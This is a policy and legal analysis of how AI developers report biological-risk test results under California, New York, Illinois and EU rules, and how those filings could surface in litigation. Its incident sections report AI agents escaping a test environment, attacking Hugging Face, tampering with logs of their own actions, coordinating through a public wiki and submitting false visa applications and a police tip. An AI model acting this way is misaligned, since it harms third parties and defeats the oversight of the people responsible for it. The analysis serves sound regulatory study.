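# Developer candor and legal exposure in confidential reporting of AI biological risks

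## What AI developers must report about biological risk, and what stays confidential

Companies that build the most capable AI models test whether those models could help someone make a biological weapon. If a test suggests that a model could, a government would want to know. Publishing the full results could do harm, because an attacker could learn which model to use and which steps it helps with. Legislators in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have responded with a mixture of public disclosure and confidential filings, which are reports to a government body that the law or an agreement keeps from general release. People disagree about whether that confidentiality makes developers frank, and the public cannot see the filings that could settle the question.

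Supporters of a confidential channel argue that scientists will write more candidly if their reports are not made public. An honest account of a biological test includes awkward admissions, such as that the team could not rule out a serious effect or that its experts disagreed about what the scores meant. No company wants these to appear in a newspaper or a rival's sales pitch. Supporters say confidentiality lets the developer send officials its doubts along with its scores, early enough for them to act.

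Skeptics answer that a company's lawyers worry less about the public than about a plaintiff who, after a disaster, demands every document showing that the company knew of the risk, or an attorney general who can seek penalties for a misleading statement. Keeping a report out of the newspapers removes neither legal risk. On this view, the safest report for the company is a minimal one that is literally true and meets the legal duty but omits information the recipient would want. Secrecy may even make such a report easier to file, since no outside scientist will see how little it contains.

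The disagreement is mostly about what developers fear. An exemption from open-records laws should make them considerably more candid if they fear publicity, but it does very little if they fear lawsuits and penalties. The California Legislature did not take a side. In *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the first of the state laws, it justified secrecy by saying that the filings may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. It did not claim that secrecy would produce fuller reports.

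Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can compel the other, and outsiders, to hand over relevant documents. A privilege lets someone withhold a communication or document from a court or an opposing party; the best known is the one between client and lawyer. A safe harbor protects a party from a stated legal consequence if the party meets certain conditions, such as prompt and honest reporting.

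### What a biological test produces

A biological capability evaluation measures how far a model could help someone acquire, make or use a biological weapon. Evaluators may ask the model expert-written questions, or have specialists probe whether its advice is sound. They may also run a controlled trial in which one group attempts a harmless stand-in task with the model while another group has only internet search. The difference in the groups' performance is the model's uplift. Evaluators prefer to work with safeguards removed, since a refusal reveals little about what a model knows. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, the EU's Code of Practice provides for access to models without safeguards where security allows, and recommends at least twenty business days of it before release.

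Testing a model for biological risk usually produces a set of scores, some of them noisy, and someone's judgment about whether they indicate a danger. A summary can be accurate even if it gives the judgment without the scores, or the scores without the team's debate about them.

### The three state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators in both states copied California's definitions almost word for word.

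All three laws apply to "frontier" models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Large developers, whose annual revenue including affiliates exceeds $500 million, have heavier duties. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The listed ways a model could do so include giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a biological weapon. Lawmakers excluded information that anyone could already find in substantially similar form outside a foundation model, so a developer has to determine what its model adds to the existing literature, which is roughly what an uplift trial measures.

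The definitions would ordinarily exclude a specialist model trained only on protein or genome data, because a covered model must have a broad training set and be designed for general output. The developer of an excluded model would not have to file anything for it, however capable it was.

Within that scope, information leaves the developer by three routes.

When a large developer assesses the catastrophic risk from its own internal use of frontier models, it must send the state a summary every quarter or on another reasonable schedule. In California, the developer can choose another schedule by notifying the Office of Emergency Services, which takes confidential submissions through its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. In New York, summaries go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new body within the state's Department of Financial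 Services, and the agency must agree to any other schedule. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that the department's guidance already sets quarterly deadlines. The Illinois text also requires agreement to a different schedule.

**Critical safety incidents.** Four events count:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), or their alteration or theft, where death or injury results;
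- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they have enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. In New York, a formal determination also starts the 72 hours. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours. The report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" and, in some versions, a note on internal use, so two paragraphs are enough to meet the requirement.

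Before or when it deploys a new frontier model, a large developer must publish a transparency report that summarizes its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. It may make redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify them as far as those concerns permit and keep the unredacted text for five years.

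Nobody in the California or New York government receives that full text under this provision. Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to unredacted versions of what the developer published. However, the auditor checks compliance with the statute and the developer's own safety framework rather than giving a second opinion on whether a model is dangerous.

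Officials also have little say over what a good summary contains. When SB 53 was still a bill, staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee observed that it set no particular standards for the disclosures and required developers only to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, describes this as a deliberate bargain in which the state trusts the companies, which hold much of the expertise, to disclose their evidence, and government bodies check the claims. According to the report, California has yet to ensure, among other things, that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

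### A bad result and no incident

Suppose a large developer finds in March that a new model, planned for release in September, gives substantial uplift on a biological task. Nobody has been hurt, and the model has not deceived anyone. None of the four incident definitions applies, so no incident-reporting deadline starts in any of the three states.

It is less clear whether the quarterly summary must mention the March scores. The summary covers risk from *internal* use, while the usual worry about biology is that an outsider will misuse a released product. A developer could conclude that internal use adds little biological risk because its staff are few and vetted, and file a summary that reports this conclusion but omits the scores. Another developer might treat the same scores as central, because an employee could misuse a model that lacks safeguards or because autonomous agents already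 use the model for laboratory work. The statute's wording allows both readings. The duty applies to "any assessment" of internal-use risk that the developer makes, and the developer itself writes the published framework that must describe how it assesses such risk.

If the developer deploys the model in September, its public report will include a summary of the finding, subject to redaction. If it shelves the model instead, no public report is required, and the state may never learn of the most alarming result of the year. Giving the model to an outside evaluator does not trigger a report either, because all three statutes exclude that from "deployment". This arrangement is odd for biological risk, because the confidential channel covers risk from the developer's own use of the model, while evidence about what outsiders could do with it goes into a public document from which the developer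 may remove the sensitive parts.

### The European Union and US federal testing

The EU's threshold is a tenth of the American one. According to Kodama and Chen, a company that trains a model with at least 10^25 operations and deploys it in the EU must meet the AI Act's safety requirements unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. Most large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, have signed the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice, which explains how to comply. Meta declined, so it must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Signatories have worked under the Code since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026.

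The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capability, normally with independent external evaluators as well as its own staff. By the time a developer places a model on the market, it must also give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report that sets out the risk analysis and the reasons for going ahead. Of these regimes, the Code most clearly requires developers to give a government their biological findings even when nothing has gone wrong. The duty still depends on release, so it can leave out a model that stays inside the company.

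Serious incidents follow a separate timetable:

- 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

Signatories send updates at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and they file a final report within 60 days of its resolution. Those reports must cover root causes and the chain of events, which is much more detail than California's short and plain statement requires.

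In the United States, federal testing of AI models under an executive order of June 2026 is voluntary, so the order creates no duty to report a finding. If a developer does share a result, how it is handled depends on the developer's agreement with the agency and on general federal records law, which has an exemption for confidential commercial information. Congress writes the exemptions in that law, and a president cannot add to them by order. Voluntary testing alone would not replace the state filings either. California and New York officials may accept compliance with a federal law or guidance document in place of their own incident reports, but only if it sets incident-reporting standards at least as strict. Illinois also requires equivalent independent audits.

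| Filing | Recipient | Deadline | Confidentiality clause | Must a developer report a biological test result with no incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53: internal-use risk summary | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer specifies | § 22757.13(f), records exemption; § 22757.13(b)(2), need-to-know access | Only if it belongs to an assessment of internal-use risk |
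| California SB 53: critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to an appropriate authority if death or serious injury is imminent | § 22757.13(f) | No |
| New York RAISE: internal-use risk summary | DIGIT | Every three months, or a schedule DIGIT accepts | § 1422(6), records exemption; § 1422(2)(b), authorized access only | Only if it belongs to an assessment of internal-use risk |
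| New York RAISE: critical safety incident | DIGIT | 72 hours; 24 hours to an appropriate authority if death or serious injury is imminent | § 1422(6) | No |
| Illinois SB 315: internal-use risk summary | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Every three months, or another agreed schedule | Section 15(f)(2), records exemption; Section 15(b)(2), need-to-know access | Only if it belongs to an assessment of internal-use risk |
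| Illinois SB 315: critical safety incident | The same agency and the Attorney General | 72 hours; 24 hours to an appropriate authority if death or serious injury is imminent | Section 15(f)(1) | No |
| All three states: transparency report | The public, on the developer's website | Before or at deployment | None; the developer may redact | Yes, in summary, if a large developer tested under its framework and deploys the model |
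| EU Code of Practice: model report | European AI Office | By the time the model goes on the market | AI Act, Article 78 | Yes, for signatories |
| EU Code of Practice: serious incident | European AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Act, Article 78 | No |
| US executive order of June 2026: voluntary testing | Federal evaluators | None | Agreement with the agency; general federal records law | No |

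### Three things "confidential" can mean

A developer's lawyer will want to know what "confidential" means in a reporting statute. It can mean that the agency may refuse public requests for the filing, that litigants cannot obtain it through discovery, or that the agency itself may not use it for certain purposes, such as penalizing the developer. Lawyers call this last restriction a use limitation.

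All three states provide an exemption from public-records requests. Illinois's law is the most clearly drafted. It exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and unredacted audit reports from the state's Freedom of Information Act. California's exemption covers incident reports "submitted to the Office of Emergency Services" and internal-use summaries. Read literally, it does not cover the 24-hour warning about an imminent danger, which a developer may give to a police force or another safety agency instead. Any protection for a warning given to one of those agencies would depend on the general exemptions that apply to that agency's records.

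New York's exemption clause cites the wrong section. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the codified reporting section, exempts internal-use assessments filed "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but the duty to file them is in section 1422 itself. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislators evidently meant it, because the same section requires DIGIT to set up a confidential channel for these summaries, though a cautious lawyer would still notice the error.

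Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and others who apply the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain, particularly to protect trade secrets and public and national security. A separate EU regulation, with its own exceptions, governs requests for Commission documents.

The reporting provisions in California, New York and Illinois do not create a privilege or bar a court from ordering a developer to produce its copy of a filing. California's act does "not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's engrossed bill have the same language. The RAISE Act also creates no private right of action, so private parties cannot sue for a breach of the reporting duty itself, but an injured person can still sue on other grounds and ask for the reports as evidence. In Europe, Article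 78 binds the authorities that hold the information, but it gives a developer no privilege in an American court.

The states have rules about who may handle a filing. California restricts internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know. Its list of reports that officials may pass to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies includes incident reports but omits those summaries. However, no provision prevents the state from opening an enforcement case based on what a developer filed.

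New York's arrangement is the most open about sharing reports with enforcers. DIGIT may send incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies, and it must consider sending them to the Attorney General, who can sue for penalties under the act and who announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026. In Illinois, incident reports go directly to the Attorney General. Article 78 doesn't give developers immunity either, since the interests it protects include the effective conduct of inspections and investigations.

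States may also share the filings they receive with other states. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes doing this with confidential AI safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. More officials would then have a chance to notice a worrying finding. New York's exemption covers a report that DIGIT passes on, but only under New York's own records law, so another state's law or an agreement between the agencies would have to keep that state's copy confidential.

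## From test result to filing: how developers word and time their reports

A test result usually goes through five steps before an official reads about it in a confidential filing. Someone chooses a test, the team writes up the outcome, lawyers review the text, senior staff compare the result with the company's own danger threshold, and the company files the report. Information can be lost at each step even if no one writes anything false.

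Outsiders rarely see how developers turn a test result into a filing. However, one public trial investigated the same question that developers investigate in private, and its full results show how much a short summary can leave out.

### Choosing what to measure

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial run by Active Site, a research organization in Massachusetts. The team recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a working laboratory over eight weeks. Seventy-six could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from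 its genetic sequence. The preregistered main outcome was completion of the three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

Each of these choices limits what a developer can later report. A trial with novices provides little evidence about what a trained biologist could do with the same model. The organizers supplied the equipment and materials, so the results don't measure the difficulty of getting them. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with AI access never uploaded an image for a model to analyze, so more skilled users might have got more help. Hong and colleagues state these limits and warn against treating their result as an estimate of worst-case risk. A developer that ran the same trial could describe it accurately in one sentence without mentioning the limits, leaving officials to work them out.

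Leading models outperform experts on some biology question sets, yet the novice trial found no clear gain in the laboratory. A developer that reports only question scores may therefore overstate the danger from novices. Reporting only a novice trial, however, may understate the danger from people with training. A developer that decides not to run a test has no result to report.

Hiring outside evaluators helps less if the developer sets their scope. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyze the attack, but only for a period that ended on 13 July. OpenAI says it learned of its agents' role a week later. The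 San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that the researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem. Their 91-page analysis could be entirely accurate and still leave out OpenAI's response.

### Two accurate summaries of one trial

Four of the 77 participants with AI help completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with internet only (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI help cutting the success rate by three quarters, more than doubling it, or anything in between.

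The interval is so wide because only nine people finished. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the rates the team observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

Other results leaned toward some benefit from AI. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger and significant. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team monitored. After the trial, the researchers fitted a statistical model that pools all five tasks, so that tasks with many successes inform the estimates for tasks with few. They estimated that success on a typical task was about 1.4 times as likely with AI help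 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any positive effect.

Suppose a developer held these data and had to summarize them for a government. A minimal filing might read:

In a randomized controlled trial with 153 novices, access to frontier AI models did not significantly increase completion of a laboratory workflow that models virus production (5.2% with AI, 6.6% with internet only). Among all participants, no individual task showed a significant difference.

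A candid filing would need more space:

> Nine of 153 novices completed the workflow, four with AI help and five without. These are too few to tell whether AI helps. We had expected many more, and the trial would probably have missed a doubling of the odds of success. Other results suggest some benefit. AI users were ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps, and among participants with near-complete attendance, more AI users succeeded at cell culture (51 of 64, against 40 of 64). In an analysis we did not plan in advance, the estimated improvement was about 1.4-fold per task, with a plausible range from a one-quarter reduction to a 2.6-fold increase. We tested mid-2025 models with novices and supplied the materials. We do not know how newer models or trained users would perform. We think the benefit is modest, but we cannot exclude a larger one.

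Every statement in both versions is true. An official who read only the first would learn that a well-designed experiment had found no effect, and would have little reason to ask more. An official who read the second would learn that the main comparison was inconclusive and that the remaining evidence suggests modest help, and would know to ask for the trial to be repeated with current models and more participants before the next release.

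The minimal version is hard to criticize because it follows good scientific practice. Researchers register a main outcome in advance so they cannot later pick the result they like best, and the trial's abstract leads with that outcome. A statistician who distrusts unplanned analyses and a lawyer who wants a short filing could easily agree on the same two sentences. An official would then struggle to show that the company had hidden anything.

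A selective summary can also exaggerate. "AI may raise novices' success rate by as much as 2.6 times" is defensible from the interval, but it omits the possibility that AI made no difference or even lowered the rate. A candid report gives the recipient the full range and the reasons for it, whether they suggest more risk or less.

Small changes of method are also easy to omit. The researchers lowered the amount of virus that counted as success after the trial ended, but before they knew which participants had used AI. They disclosed the change and gave a practical reason for it. Readers could not otherwise have judged whether it mattered.

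### What legal review removes

Developers don't publish their lawyers' edits, so most claims about this step are inferred from incentives. A lawyer reviewing a draft will ask which sentences the law requires and which could hurt the company later. Test scores are likely to stay in, since they are facts and someone may ask for them. Opinions are more likely to be cut, such as an evaluator's remark that the model's advice alarmed two virologists, or that the model improved more than expected on its predecessor. Cutting those remarks leaves every number correct but removes the expert judgment that an official without a biology laboratory most needs. A company can also keep such remarks out of the draft by telling staff which words to avoid, as General Motors did for employees who wrote about vehicle defects.

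Some cuts are justified because they prevent misuse, but a reader of a redacted document usually cannot tell these from cuts made to avoid embarrassment. Even the Active Site trial went before an advisory board with experts in biosecurity, virology and national security, which assessed the risks of publishing and authorized publication. Two funders each had a seat on that board, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. Hong and colleagues disclose this and say that the funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct.

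Hugging Face and OpenAI, the company responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, each published a report on it, which allows a rare comparison. Forlini found Hugging Face's report slightly shorter but more technical, with lines of code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI's 37 pages were almost all text. They left out the prompt that its researchers had given the agents, as well as messages between agents that OpenAI staff had already shown at a security conference. Secrecy can hardly explain the omission of messages that were already public, but this doesn't show that lawyers removed them. OpenAI may have thought them unnecessary.

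California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications that contained only "high-level descriptions of select security incidents". It also alleges that OpenAI told the office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026), the state says it does not know the full scope of the problem because the company has not answered its detailed questions. OpenAI disputes this account. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, a spokesperson said the company had engaged constructively with the office and would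 continue to do so.

These are one side's allegations, and a company under investigation has more reason to be guarded than one making a routine filing. But if the allegations are accurate, they show what a large developer hands over when it expects the recipient to sue.

### Judging the result against a threshold

Large developers publish safety frameworks that define levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level requires. When a model is ready, senior staff decide which level it has reached. A long set of noisy test results then becomes a short phrase in the system card, the public document that describes the model and its tests.

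Two announcements from 2025 set the pattern for how developers report biological risks. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, which it called precautionary. It could no longer clearly rule out that the model had passed its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it had not determined that the model had done so. In July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability, also as a precaution, and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

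| Wording | What an official learns | What the official still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold not reached | The developer believes that the model falls short | How close it came, and whether the tests could have detected the capability |
| Cannot rule out | The tests did not settle the question | Whether the developer thinks the danger is likely or remote |
| As a precaution | The developer added safeguards | Whether it believes that the model needs them |
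| Threshold reached | The developer accepts that the model is dangerous by its own definition | How far past the threshold it is, and for which users |

The cautious phrases may be honest. The Active Site results could not rule out a doubling of success, and a careful scientist would say so. Most safety researchers would want a developer to add safeguards before it has proof, because waiting would put other people's lives at greater risk.

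The same phrases also let developers disclose less. A developer that writes "We treated the model as High" reports a decision without admitting that "the model can help a novice make a weapon," which a plaintiff could read to a jury. A developer that writes "cannot rule out" gets credit for prudence without disclosing whether its own experts put the chance at 2% or 60%.

Readers of a system card cannot tell which motive produced the wording, and both may be present. A government recipient can judge better because it can see what else the confidential filing says. A candid filing would add a rough probability, the results on each side, any disagreement among the experts, and the evidence that would change the developer's mind. If the filing only repeats the sentence from the system card, confidentiality has not made the developer more candid.

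The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 arose from the developer's control over its own threshold, though it concerned cybersecurity rather than biology. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026 and rated it "High" for cyber risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards at this level against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work, and that OpenAI had not applied them. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so failing to do so could lead to a penalty.

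OpenAI denied any violation. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards applied only if high cyber risk occurred together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company said the model had not demonstrated such autonomy in proxy tests and that its internal experts agreed. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found no ambiguity. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

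A biological case could follow the same course. A framework might require safeguards once a model gives novices "significant" uplift, and the developer would decide what counts as significant, which test to use as a proxy and whether the model had passed. It could then report that the model "did not demonstrate" the capability. That phrase means much less after a trial with a 36% chance of detecting a doubled effect than after one with a 90% chance, so a recipient needs to know the trial's power as well as its result.

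### Filing, and the date of discovery

The legal deadlines for incident reports start on the day the developer discovers an incident or has reason to believe one occurred. A company therefore has to decide which day that was, as well as what to write. The incidents of 2026 are the best public record of how developers make these decisions, although none involved biology.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When it told those affected | When it told the public |
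|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 19–20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic models submit 20 US visa applications | 19 in August 2025, one in May 2026 | Late September 2026 | 8 October | 9 October |
| Anthropic model sends police a false tip about a homicide | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |

The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's technical report. The Anthropic dates come from PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*.

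The companies moved fairly quickly once they had established what happened. OpenAI informed Hugging Face on the day it concluded that its agents were probably responsible, and Anthropic took nine days to tell the police. Much longer delays came before discovery. Anthropic found the visa applications more than a year after the first ones, in a review of old test transcripts begun in July and later widened. A developer that rarely searches its records can therefore inform the government a year late without missing any reporting deadline.

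The date of discovery is open to argument. Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July, and OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July. OpenAI concedes that some earlier signals could have triggered an earlier response, and Mission Local reports that the company acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed the signs. The date used could decide whether a report was on time, and a company's lawyers would prefer the latest one they could defend.

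Europe and California also responded differently to the attack. A European Commission spokesman confirmed on 23 July that OpenAI had notified the Commission (Swissinfo, *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*). Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the AI Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones.

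A deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had died or been injured, which rules out most of the law's categories. But one category covers deception of the developer outside a test designed to provoke it, and requires a material increase in catastrophic risk rather than an injury. METR and Redwood found that the agents had tampered with logs of their own actions, and the test was designed to measure hacking skill rather than deception. A lawyer could therefore argue that the attack was reportable, depending on what counts as a material increase in risk. The official's answer shows how easily a developer could conclude the opposite and file nothing.

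Lawmakers had narrowed these categories by amending the bill so that some incidents count only if they cause harm, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organization GovAI, recommends adding near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. OpenAI has also asked for SB 53 to be strengthened to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could breach a third party's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

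According to the European Commission, OpenAI reported one later incident but did not formally report another. In the first, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used a German wiki as a message board between 11 May and 2 July. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed in September that it had received an incident report, but would not say when it received it. In the second, known as RubyGems, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) that OpenAI had sent no formal report, although the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported.

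The AI Office has also given a rare public indication of how a recipient judged developers' disclosures. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their summer incidents because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. This is some evidence that voluntary disclosure falls short, but it doesn't show how complete the formal filings were. Formal requests don't necessarily signal distrust either, since the Commission had already sent them to more than 30 AI providers by 1 September.

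Other incidents followed the same summer. Bot Mutiny's tracker lists a case in which OpenAI agents accessed a Medicare portal in Australia, and California's complaint refers to foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information.

### What carries over to biology

Developers would probably report biological test results less well than their handling of the 2026 incidents suggests. The victim of a cyberattack may notice it and disclose it first, as Hugging Face did, and outside researchers exposed the use of the German wiki. A biological test result has no victim and usually no outside witness, so a developer feels less pressure to report it before someone else does. It also has no obvious date of discovery, because scores arrive over weeks and the experts may still disagree about them when the model is released.

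Anthropic's October report is evidence on the other side. The visa applications were incomplete and nobody processed them, and a spam filter caught the false tip before detectives saw it, so the company could probably have kept quiet for some time. It reviewed its own records and disclosed the cases anyway. But it did so after a summer of intense scrutiny, and it judged that the cases had done very little harm. A finding that a model could help build a weapon would be much more damaging to admit.

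Outsiders cannot tell whether developers have been equally open about biology in their confidential filings, because those filings are exempt from records requests. They cannot compare a filing with the matching system card or check whether an official asked a follow-up question. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Starting in 2027, the law requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish an anonymized annual report on critical safety incidents, but the report need not cover the summaries of internal-use risk, which are the California filings most likely to contain a biological test result.

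## How a confidential report can reach a court or an investigator

To see how much the public-records exemption protects a developer in a lawsuit, suppose a large developer tests a new model with novices in March and sends its quarterly summary to California in April. The candid summary gives the scores, reports that two of five outside virologists thought the model had passed the company's danger threshold, and explains that senior staff chose to release it with extra filters. Eighteen months later, someone gets past the filters, produces a pathogen with the model's help, and releases it, killing sixty people. Their families sue the developer in California for negligence. Investors sue separately under federal securities law because the company had told them its safeguards were adequate.

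By then the April summary is one item in a long paper trail.

| Document | Who holds it | What the plaintiffs would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores and trial data | The developer | What the model could do |
| Messages between evaluators | The developer | Whether the experts were alarmed |
| Drafts with lawyers' comments | The developer and its law firm | What someone took out |
| The April summary | The developer and the state | What the company told officials it knew |
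| Unredacted transparency report | The developer | What the public version left out |
| Internal safety complaints | The developer's officers and directors | Whether the people in charge had a warning |

California's SB 53 creates part of this trail. It requires large developers to give staff who work on these risks an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. The company must share those concerns and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. The rule should help warnings reach the people in charge, but it also produces evidence of when those people received them.

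### Two copies of one filing

The families' lawyers might start with the Office of Emergency Services. A public-records request would fail because SB 53 exempts the summary, but a subpoena issued in the lawsuit is governed by different rules. The leading example is the California Court of Appeal's *Marylander v. Superior Court* (2000). A former hospital executive, accused of concealing that a company was overpaying for two hospitals, sought memos that state officials had written for the Governor's office about the company's finances. The state refused, citing a records exemption for the Governor's correspondence. The court held that such exemptions do not decide what a litigant can obtain. A party to a lawsuit has a stronger interest in seeing the evidence than a member of the public, who may request a record out of idle curiosity.

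The state could still claim the official-information privilege in California's Evidence Code, which covers information a public employee acquired in confidence. The privilege is absolute if a statute forbids disclosure. Otherwise, a judge weighs the need for secrecy against the litigant's need for the document. SB 53's exemption lets the office refuse a records request but does not forbid disclosure. The office's best argument for absolute protection is probably the separate rule that limits internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know, but a court would have to decide whether that rule forbids disclosure.

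If the judge weighs the two interests, one factor is whether the litigant can get the material elsewhere. The families can get it from the developer, which has a copy, so the state might be allowed to withhold its own copy without keeping the contents secret.

The developer has to produce relevant documents unless a privilege covers them, and the official-information privilege belongs to the public body. The Evidence Code allows that body to stop "another" from disclosing official information, so the state could try to intervene. But the developer had its test results before any official did, so it is hard to describe them as information the state acquired. The state's argument is a little stronger for the summary itself, but it does not help with drafts, raw scores and staff messages, because the state never received them.

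Legislators can give reports stronger protection by barring their use in civil suits, as a Hawaii safety statute does. The statute, quoted by the Hawaii Office of Information Practices (1995), covers reports made in administering the law and bars their use "whether as evidence or as discovery" in civil suits over the same events. Hawaii can still use the reports to enforce the statute. California, New York and Illinois have no such clause in their reporting provisions for AI developers.

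### What the documents would prove

To win a negligence claim, the families must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care against a harm it could foresee. The developer will say that a criminal caused the deaths. That defense is weaker if a summary the developer wrote eighteen months earlier describes the same kind of misuse.

Internal safety records can prove more than foresight. In the Ninth Circuit case *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc.* (1992), a ship's officer who had slipped on a deck sued the cruise line and asked for its safety committee's minutes. The judges explained that he needed them because such records can show what a company knew about a hazard, whether it thought the hazard dangerous, whether it told someone to fix it, and what that person did.

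Confidential reports can also support punitive damages, which a jury awards to punish a defendant rather than to compensate a victim. California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice can include conscious disregard for other people's safety. When the defendant is a corporation, an officer, director or managing agent must be at fault. A risk summary that senior staff approved would be evidence that those people knew of the risk. *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a case about a fire in a Ford Pinto, is the standard warning for corporate lawyers. The Ninth Circuit recalled that a Ford memo on the cost of safety changes had exposed the company to enormous punitive damages. The jury awarded $125 million, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million.

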